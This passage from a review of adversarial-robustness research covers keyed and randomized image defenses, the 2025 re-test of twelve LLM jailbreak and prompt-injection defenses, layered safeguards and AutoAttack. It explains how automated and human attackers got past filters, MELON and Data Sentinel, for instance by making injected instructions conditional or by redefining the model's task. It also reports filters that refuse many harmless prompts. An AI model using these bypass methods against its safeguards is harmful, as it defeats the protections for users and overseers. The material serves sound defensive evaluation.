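| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 1% | 92% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 7.5% | 100% | 11.5% | 12% to 13% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast gradient sign | 8.6% | 61% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

These results provide little evidence of how well the defense resists the attacker in the threat model. Taran and colleagues appear to have made the adversarial examples on the ordinary network and then tested them on the keyed one, as an attacker unaware of the defense would. The attacker in their threat model has the data and architecture needed to train a substitute network with a different pixel order, but they report no such attack.

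Instead they argue that a key as long as the image makes guessing infeasible. This is correct, since 784 pixels have about $10^{1930}$ possible orders. They also consider an attacker who trains a "bypass" to imitate the secret step, but rule out this attack because the attacker never sees that step's output. Besides the secret key, this argument relies on their assumption that protected servers or chips hide the system's internal results and parameters. They also do not list the trained weights among the things the attacker knows.

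The follow-up paper, *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), uses several processing channels with their own secret keys and again assumes that the attacker knows the data and architecture.

### Shuffling within small blocks

Shuffling a whole image works badly on photographs because it separates neighboring pixels. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, measured 65% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with the Taran method, against 95% for an ordinary network. Their defense divides the image into small square blocks and applies the same keyed change inside each block, leaving the blocks in place. One version shuffles the color values in a block, as they first proposed in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020). A second inverts half of the values,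 and a third encrypts half of them.

With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the encrypting version had 92.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 91.5% under projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. A network defended by a fast form of adversarial training had 46% accuracy under the same attack.

AprilPyone and Kiya cite the two conditions and claim to meet both. Replacing the key is slower than it is for a cipher, because the defender has to retrain the network, which took 200 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images in their experiments. Their claim that nobody can extract the key from the model depends on the block size. A 2-by-2 block has 12 color values, and the inverting version of the defense inverts six of them, so there are only 924 possible patterns. The attacker in their threat model may have the trained weights, and could try each pattern on some labeled images and keep the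 one with the highest accuracy. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels allow about $3\times10^{13}$ inversion patterns, or about $10^{61}$ ways to shuffle the values.

They designed three adaptive attacks. The first estimates the real key by random or heuristic guessing, alters the transformed image, and then reverses the transformation with the estimated key. The second averages gradients over 30 keys. The third trains a substitute network with the attacker's own key and transfers adversarial examples from it. They report that the defense remained robust and that a key close to the real one was hard to find.

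The averaging attack, EOT, is poorly suited to this defense. EOT works when a defense might use any of the sampled transformations, but this defense always uses the same one. The network gives reliable answers only with the key used in training, so gradients computed with 30 wrong keys may be of little use.

### An attack that does not need the key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke the block shuffle without recovering its key or guessing another. Their attacker has the trained weights of the classifier $f$ but cannot compute the secret transformation that comes before it. The attacker therefore trains a stand-in $h_\psi$, which is another network with adjustable weights $\psi$:

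$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f(h_\psi(x)), y)\right]$$

The attacker feeds ordinary labeled images through the stand-in $h_\psi$ and then the real classifier $f$, keeping the weights of $f$ fixed and adjusting the stand-in until $f$ gives the right answers. Because $f(h_\psi(x))$ has usable gradients, the attacker can run projected gradient descent on it and submit the resulting images to the defended system. Rusu and colleagues call this method Parametric Bypass Approximation.

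The attack reduced the accuracy of the block shuffle on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 0%. Against adversarial examples transferred from other networks, the defense still had 69% accuracy for changes measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. The stand-in is essentially the bypass that Taran and colleagues had considered, but the attacker can train it with correct labels and the classifier's weights, without seeing the output of the secret step. The method does not directly apply to a system that also keeps its weights hidden.

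Rusu and colleagues also proposed their own keyed defense, LINAC. For each image, it trains a small network to give the color at every pixel position, then passes values from one of that network's hidden layers to the classifier in place of the pixels. The key is a 64-bit number that determines the small network's starting weights and the order in which it trains on the pixels. They attacked LINAC on CIFAR-10 in several ways, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

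| Attack on LINAC | How it deals with the key | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from an ordinary network | Ignores it | 82% |
| Transfer from ten LINAC substitutes | Uses ten other keys | 76% |
| Transfer from ten simplified substitutes, using BPDA | Uses other keys | 51% |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained network | Ignores it | 39% |
| Learned stand-in for the transformation | Replaces the transformation | 35% |

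If they had stopped after the first two attacks, they could have reported robust accuracy above 75%. They did not claim that LINAC is robust, and the 35% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at about the same perturbation budget against attackers who had full knowledge of it.

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, two of whom had designed the block shuffle, accepted that adaptive attacks could bypass it. Their new defense starts from a public network trained on ImageNet and retrains only the first and last layers on shuffled images, once for each of up to five keys. It picks a key at random for each image. Retraining takes a single pass over the data, so the defender can replace a key with much less computation than before. The defender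 also hides the weights of the retrained layers, which the stand-in attack would need.

In tests by MaungMaung and colleagues, an attack on the public network left about 65% accuracy, while an attack on a copy retrained with a guessed key left about 70%. An attacker who knows the defense can also use the first attack, so the true robust accuracy is at most about 65%. When the attacker averaged over their own keys, the attack succeeded 8% of the time with one key, 11% with three and 15% with five. The success rate was still rising when the tests stopped, and the researchers called for further testing with adaptive attacks.

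### Where the analogy with a cipher breaks down

An attacker who knows everything about a well-designed cipher except the key can do little better than try keys, so the number of possible keys is a reasonable measure of the cipher's security. But an attacker of a classifier only wants a wrong answer and doesn't need the key to get one. For a classifier, the number of possible keys measures only how hard the key is to guess, and guessing the key is just one way to attack the system.

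Attacks can work without the key because useful classifiers have to agree on ordinary images. Two networks trained with different keys must both recognize almost every picture of a dog, so they may depend on many of the same features. An altered image that hides those features can fool both. In tests of LINAC, an adversarially trained network with no key produced much better attacks than ten substitutes that used the real defense with other keys.

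Wrong keys also behave differently than in a good cipher, where a key with a single wrong digit yields nonsense. When Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys on their classifier, accuracy averaged around 30% and reached 57% with the best key, compared with 93% for the right key and 10% for guessing among ten classes. A block shuffle that differs from the right one in only two positions would leave most of each image in the arrangement the network was trained on. An attacker with the weights can therefore tell a better guess from a worse one and improve it gradually, much as in the training of the stand-in.

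A cipher should also turn a small change in the message into a large, unpredictable change in the result. This harms a classifier, because a robust classifier should give the same answer after a small change. The conflict appeared when a team from Google and Google DeepMind put part of a real cipher in front of a neural network.

### A keyed defense in Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a network that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Gmail was using the same weights that Google had published. The team could make Magika misidentify a file 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes. They then looked for something that Gmail could keep secret while Magika stayed public.

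Simple secrets did not help much. Retraining the network from a different random starting point cut the success rate of a 10-byte attack from 90% to 35%, but attackers could regain most of that success by training several substitute networks and fooling all of them at once. When the secret was which parts of a file the network reads, attackers using up to 4,096 substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time. They could also submit probe files and use the network's answers to narrow down the hidden positions, so this secret failed the second condition.

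The defense that worked best used the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher that scrambles data 16 bytes at a time in repeated rounds. The team encrypted the network's input with a secret key and trained the network on the result, but used only one round, while full AES uses at least ten. The network became much less accurate when they used more rounds or chained the blocks together, so that the encryption of each block depended on the one before. Cryptographers recommend against encrypting blocks separately because identical blocks then give identical results and reveal patterns in the data, but a classifier needs the encryption to preserve some of these patterns.

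To attack this defense, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitute models with other keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. They did not recover the real key or try to train a model to imitate the encryption, which would have required the hidden weights. Even when they changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time.

This is good evidence for Nasr and colleagues' limited claim that an attacker with the public model gains no advantage against the private one. They concede that the defense fails against someone who has the key and weights, and that attackers can do better by querying the deployed system directly. A malware writer may also be able to change far more than 50 bytes, since nobody needs the file to look the same. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to make the file-type model no longer the weakest part of Gmail's protection. Google has deployed the defense,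 which adds less than a microsecond per file.

Attackers often lack a hosted service's weights, so a defender can reasonably use that advantage. Keyed defenses also have some theoretical support. Rusu and colleagues cite an argument that a classifier could be secure despite having adversarial examples if finding them took an impractical amount of computation, but they note that nobody has yet built such a classifier for images.

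### Does fresh randomness make a classifier more robust?

A defender who changes each image at random gets a new secret every time without retraining. The randomness may protect the classifier or only make it harder to test. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) examined random changes, such as blurring and color shifts, in networks that label every part of an image. These changes added little or no robustness once the attack averaged over them. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated three randomized defenses, although unpredictability made successful adversarial changes harder to find.

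Randomness can also make it harder to notice that a defense was tested against a weak attack. The Barrage of Random Transforms, a defense from 2019, applies many image changes in random order, and its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) attributes much of this apparent success to the attack used in the original evaluation, which approximated the gradients of the transformations. Under a stronger attack that used exact gradients, the defense was less robust than first reported.

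A successful attack is harder to define for a randomized defense. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should target the average of the classifier's outputs over all its random choices, so an image that fools the classifier only on one unusual draw would not count. It also argues that the 10 to 30 samples in a typical attack may be too few to estimate that average.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that an attacker may need only one unusual draw of the defense's random numbers. If a defense classifies an altered image correctly with probability $p$, and each attempt gets an independent draw, the defense withstands $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.95$, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, but at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 64% of the time. If the defender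 used the same random numbers every time, submitting the same image again would always give the same answer. This argument applies when attempts take little effort and failures carry little risk.

They then compared three randomized defenses with versions that used fixed random numbers. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. With about five or more copies, the fixed version was as robust as the random one, which suggests that the voting provides the protection. Another defense uses an energy model, which scores how typical an image is, to make the image more typical. It also did about equally well in both versions.

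The result for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with an image generator, is harder to interpret. Its measured robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal. The 21-point drop with one fixed pattern could mean that varying the noise protects some images, or that it makes the attack's gradients less useful. The comparison can't show which, because all of these figures are upper bounds.

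Tramèr and colleagues had similarly written in 2020 that defenses rarely benefit from added randomness unless they use it in a principled way. Randomized smoothing is one such use, because its noise makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. Lucas and colleagues advise against randomness only for white-box defenses, and acknowledge that randomness can hinder attackers who have to find an adversarial example through queries alone.

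## Twelve language-model defenses, re-tested in 2025

Developers usually train large language models to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input with which a user tries to get past those refusals, for example to obtain instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. Prompt injections are most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to send messages, change files or pay bills.

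Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve published defenses against these attacks. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had also re-tested image defenses, and most of its members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The new attacks' success rates are lower bounds, since stronger attacks could succeed more often.

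Nasr and colleagues thought language-model defenses were tested less well than image defenses had been ten years earlier. Designers usually replayed a fixed list of known attack texts or ran a standard attack program without adapting it to their defense.

### Four ways to search for an attack

The team used four kinds of attack, all of which follow the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores how well each one works, selects the best, and updates how it proposes new ones.

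The gradient attack adapts the method used on images. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker cannot change it by a tiny amount. The attack instead uses gradients to guess which token swaps might help, then tries them. In its original form, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a string of 20 tokens. The team considers such attacks unreliable on language models and used one against a single defense.

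In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model with no safety training writes the attack texts. It makes five attempts per session and receives the target's response and a score after each. The team ran 32 sessions for each case and adjusted the attacking model's weights to favor attempts that had scored well.

The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and asks a language model to improve on a few of them at a time. Another model grades each result from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The search could make up to 800 queries per case, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

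The fourth attack was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. After each submission, competitors could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

The paper defines three levels of access to the model: its weights and gradients, its output probabilities, or only its final output. What the attacker knew about the defense varied separately. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the method section of each defense's paper. When the defense was a filter, the search attacker saw its verdict and confidence score. The human competitors did not know that a defense might be in place. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study of agent defenses, describes the attacker in the earlier paper as white-box with full knowledge of the defense, but that fits only some of the tests.

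The team let the attacks use a lot of computing power. They argued that a defense is not secure in the way a cipher is if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

### Results for the twelve defenses

The team tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. The static figures below come from AgentDojo's fixed attack texts. The other four defenses have no static figure because the team tested them on other benchmarks. The figures for filters come from agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON come from agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

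| Type | Defense | How it works | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the text to separate trusted from untrusted parts | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks | – | 98% |
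| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on example injections | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | The same | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | The same | 0% | 71% |
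| Filter | Model Armor | The same, as a commercial Google product | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a key | – | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request | 23% | 95% |

The success rates of the static attacks are weak evidence about the defenses, because undefended models also resisted these attacks. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. A designer who used them to test any of the defenses on GPT-5 Mini would have measured a 0% success rate whether or not the defense had any effect. The search attack succeeded 100% of the time on undefended Gemini and 75% of the time on undefended GPT-5 Mini.

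The attack success rates above 95% for the two prompting defenses do not hold for every model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to raise both figures. They concluded that neither defense makes a model more robust, but for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, this conclusion depends on that expectation.

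PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but attacks still succeeded 49% to 71% of the time across the four models tested. It also blocked so much legitimate work that the Gemini agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%. Many successful injections read like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block real notices.

Nasr and colleagues compare the three training defenses with the early adversarial training of image classifiers, which also relied on weak or precomputed attacks.

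An automated attacker can also exploit the score. Against StruQ, where the goal was to make the model print a particular term, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, since language models tend to continue a repetition. This scored well but was not evidence of how well the defense worked, so the team checked all the attacks by hand.

### People against automated search

The competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a model. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

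In this comparison, up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search program had one run of 800 queries, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

The competition also shows that a defense can make individual attempts much harder and still fail. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. At 0.4%, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. These rates are noisy, however, because they depend on who submitted what. In another task, on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it.

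Human attackers may have lost their lead since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that injections from a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The injections were reused, not written for these models, so this static test doesn't show how well people would do if they attacked the models directly. The researchers' own automated attacker still reliably got past models that had seemed robust, and it did better when it ran on a more capable model. They had switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini.

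### MELON and the value of hiding a design

MELON runs the agent twice. In the first run, the agent carries out the user's request and MELON records the tool calls. For the second run, MELON replaces the request with a harmless task, summarizing what the tools returned. A summary doesn't require sending an email, so if the agent tries to send the same one in both runs, the instruction to send it probably came from the material the agent read, and MELON flags that material.

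On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because it happened to find texts that triggered the harmful action only in the first run. When the team supplied MELON's paper and implementation, the search quickly began making the instruction conditional so that the agent would ignore it while summarizing, and success rose to 95%.

Hiding MELON's design therefore protected about a fifth of the scenarios in which an informed attacker succeeded. Three-quarters of the attacks still got through, so MELON was not a good defense even with its design hidden. Fixed attacks had succeeded 23% of the time, so most of the increase from 23% to 95% did not require any knowledge of MELON.

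One pair of numbers can't establish how much secrecy helps a defense in general. The comparison covers one defense, one model and about 80 scenarios, and the two results differ by some 15 successes. Nasr and colleagues report no repeated runs for it, although they found that the search varies considerably between runs. They also didn't test whether the uninformed attacker would have caught up if given more queries. This attacker could test every attempt on the defended system, so the 76% doesn't show how often someone with only one try would succeed.

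The defender could easily replace MELON's hidden summary request, like a key, but if the design leaked, this would not restore protection against one of the attacks that the team published. That attack depends on the user's real task and gives a harmless instruction for every other task, so it should work whatever request the second run uses. The attacker has to know that there is a second run and roughly what the user wants, but not the hidden request.

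### Data Sentinel's hidden key

Data Sentinel uses a secret string somewhat like a key. Before the main model reads a text, a second model receives it along with an instruction to ignore the text and repeat the string. The defense accepts the text as safe if the second model repeats the string. Otherwise, the text has presumably distracted that model with other instructions. The designers trained the second model against adaptive injections and reported that it missed almost none.

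To succeed, an attacker must get a text past the second model and still change what the main model does. Nasr and colleagues used two tasks, judging whether a message is positive or negative and whether it is spam. They told the main model to do one task and used reinforcement learning to find texts that made it do the other. The texts got past Data Sentinel every time. The main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

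The successful text redefined the model's task rather than telling the model to abandon it, so the model sorted messages the way the attacker wanted as if that were part of its instructions. This probably explains why the second model failed to detect it. Advice about how to classify a message does not affect an instruction to repeat a string (the key), so the second model repeated the string and the text passed. The attacker needs the second model to print the key but does not need to know what it is.

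Keeping the key secret still prevents a simpler trick, in which the attacker writes the key into the text for the second model to copy. The key could also meet the two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a legitimate secret in 2019, but the defense was still insecure, as were the keyed image classifiers.

Finding the attack required more access than using it. The score combined progress toward the attacker's goal with the probability that the second model would repeat its key. An ordinary user of a hosted service would not see that probability, but someone with a copy of the second model could calculate it using their own key. The score stayed low at first, then rose sharply once the attacking model found a few texts that partly worked.

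### Knowledge, feedback and computing budget

The attackers in these tests often knew more about the defense than someone replaying old attack texts would, and they had more feedback and computing power. It is therefore hard to tell which advantage defeated the defenses. The conclusion that the defenses are not robust still holds, because a defense that claims robustness should withstand an attacker with all three. But the uncertainty matters to a designer deciding whether to publish how a defense works.

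An earlier study better isolates the effect of knowing the defense. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The defenses included detectors, warnings in the prompt, repeating the user's request, and training on failed attacks. The attacker had the weights and prompts of both the agent and the defense. Every defense failed more than half the time, even on the Llama agent, where ordinary injections had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defense.

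For two of the defenses, a perplexity filter and paraphrasing, the researchers compared attack strings made for the undefended agent with strings made for the defended one. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it catches the gibberish that gradient attacks usually produce. Paraphrasing rewrites the untrusted text to break up an optimized string.

| Defense | Agent | String made without regard to the defense | String made for the defense |
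|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Both attackers had the agent's weights and used gradients, but designing the string for the defense raised success by 26 to 52 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the informed attacker also used a different algorithm, which wrote readable text against the filter and worked in two stages against the paraphraser. The attackers' computing budgets may therefore have differed too.

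Knowing the defense helped the attacker more here than in the MELON test, where the gain was 19 points. A likely reason is that Zhan and colleagues' uninformed attacker prepared the string on an undefended agent, while the uninformed attacker against MELON could try each text on the defended agent. An attacker who gets such feedback can adapt to a defense without knowing what it is.

Ma and colleagues tested an attacker that doesn't know which defense is in place, sees only how often an injection succeeds, and gets few attempts. A language model uses the results to guess the kind of defense and write the next injection. Five of the ten defenses had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The new attacker succeeded more often than the fixed attacks against four of those five, including PIGuard, where the success rate rose from 0% to 28%.

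That is well below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues achieved against PIGuard. Their search had access to the filter's confidence score and could make 800 queries, but the models and tasks also differed. Ma and colleagues set a harder goal, because each injection had to work for several user requests.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise used attackers who revise an injection after seeing the outcome, and tested seven of the same twelve defenses. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the attackers' highest success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, also a small model, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. Outcome feedback is therefore enough to show that static tests are too optimistic, but attacks that use it don't always reach success rates near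 90%.

To isolate the effect of knowing the defense, an experiment would give the same attacker the same number of queries with and without a description of the defense, and repeat this over many defenses and runs. The MELON comparison comes closest. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) does not separate the effect of knowing the defense from that of refining the attack, because its uninformed attacker uses a fixed pop-up window while its informed attacker keeps refining one.

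### Defenses that limit what an agent can do

Nasr and colleagues left out an important group of defenses, such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any untrusted material, so an injection cannot add a new one. They skipped these because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios, and added that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. The twelve failures therefore provide little evidence about this approach.

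Progent, a related defense, checks each tool call against rules outside the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it on a Qwen2.5-7B agent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They targeted Progent's weakest part, a language model that writes and updates the rules. Their injection presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved, hoping to get this model to permit it. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defense. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%.

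The adaptive attack was weak, since it did worse than the standard one, which an informed attacker could also have used. Choosing the better of the two for each application gives an average success rate of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried one hand-written attack on one small model, their work had not been peer-reviewed, and their company develops security tools of this kind. They say the result is consistent with such defenses being harder to beat but does not prove it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

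Ma and colleagues independently found that Progent was the only one of the five defenses that their automated attacker could not noticeably weaken. That attacker did not know Progent's rules, however, so nobody has yet reported a strong, optimized attack on Progent by someone who knows them.

These rules depend on knowing what the user wants. If the user asks the agent to pay a particular bill, any other payment is suspicious. But if the user asks it to do whatever an email requests, no rule can easily separate the email's legitimate requests from injected ones. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users left the choice of action open in this way.

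Two other studies report defenses that withstood adaptive attacks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a mathematical proof that injected text cannot authorize an action. No attacker in its tests managed to authorize one this way, not even the attacker who knew the most about the system. The proof doesn't cover what the model writes. Separate prompts protect its answers, and that protection weakened modestly under adaptive attack.

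In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits this task because the developer knows in advance which secrets to block.

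### Layers of safeguards

Developers often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards against jailbreaks, mainly on Vicuna-7B. Suppose that two safeguards let a prompt through with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and that the correlation between their failures is $\rho$. The prompt gets past both with probability

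$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When the failures are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the probabilities multiply. Under attack, a filter for improbable text failed 72% of the time and a filter for unusual tokens failed 74% of the time. With independent failures, a prompt would get past both 53% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the two together and succeeded 72% of the time, so the second filter added no protection.

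The filter for improbable text also shows how much a safeguard's measured strength depends on the attack. It blocked every prompt ending in a meaningless optimized string but none of those that an informed attacker had written in fluent sentences.

Attacks on all seven safeguards together succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 74% on the unprotected model. Nearly all of this protection came from a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses. Without it, attacks on the other six succeeded 57% of the time. Against the guard model alone, the main attack method succeeded 3% of the time. A different method, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

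The full set of safeguards also refused 83% of the harmless prompts tested, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the safeguards stopped every attack but also refused every harmless prompt.

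## From hand-made to automated informed attacks

In most of the re-tests of image defenses, experts read a paper and its code, worked out how the defense might fail and wrote an attack for it. This work takes skill but earns little credit. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break many at once. Designers might test their own defenses more thoroughly if a program could adapt the attack for them. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no program could, but language-model agents have since begun to do parts of this work.

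### AutoAttack and the problem of settings

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that designers often ran projected gradient descent with badly chosen settings. Even those who tried to follow the 2019 guide to testing could make mistakes. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no settings from the user. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

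Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. Each starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

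The two versions differ in their loss. One uses the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. The other uses a variant of a new loss, which divides the lead of the correct class $y$ by the spread of the top scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The $z_i$ are the logits, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third largest of them. If the correct class has a logit of 9 and the other two classes have 7 and 4, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. If a designer multiplies every logit by 100, the network gives the same answers and this loss stays at −0.4. But the probability of the correct class rises from 88% to a number the computer rounds to 1, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 80% under the cross-entropy version of the attack and 41% under the version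 that used this loss.

The third attack looks for the smallest change that moves the input into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, it measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Robust accuracy fell only from 47% to 44% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, but from 67% to 27% for another.

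### What AutoAttack cannot judge

AutoAttack adjusts its step size to the network, but Croce and Hein fixed everything else before they saw the defense. It is therefore a static attack, and a defense that passes has not faced an adaptive test. They presented it as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. For some of the randomized networks they tested, they had to alter it by averaging gradients over 20 draws and leaving out the third of its component attacks.

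*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used the suite to rank defenses on a public leaderboard. It left out classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimization problem for each input. These rules excluded many of the defenses in the earlier re-tests, including thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. Croce and colleagues argued that such defenses need attacks designed for each case, and that techniques such as BPDA "can hardly be standardized".

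The suite can also overstate the robustness of a defense that follows the rules. It left a k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.5% accuracy, although Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, which is one of the warning signs from 2018. Croce and colleagues reduced accuracy to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack 30 times, while the hand-made attack of 2020 left 0.16% on the same kind of defense. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 percentage points more than the gradient attacks do. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found by other means.

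A newer case involves defenses that give the network an extra "dummy" class, which an attack can reach more easily than any real class. AutoAttack tries to make any other class score higher than the correct one. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), it therefore pushes images into the dummy class, which doesn't harm the defender, and the measured robustness is far too high. An attacker who knew about the dummy class would change the loss, much as Carlini and Wagner did in 2017 for the network with an extra class for adversarial examples.

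Both tools are still widely used. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard for robustness benchmarks and mentions a successor that also tunes the attacks' settings automatically. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark. Researchers also use RobustBench's trained networks for other purposes, as in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which takes 17 additional ImageNet classifiers from it. The accuracy of one of them was 48.4% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

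Even this automated test takes so much computation that some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped one of the four attacks, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. It estimates that these changes raised the measured accuracy by about half a percentage point. That error is small for the adversarially trained networks that top the leaderboard, but it could be larger for a new kind of defense.

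### Giving an agent the paper and the code

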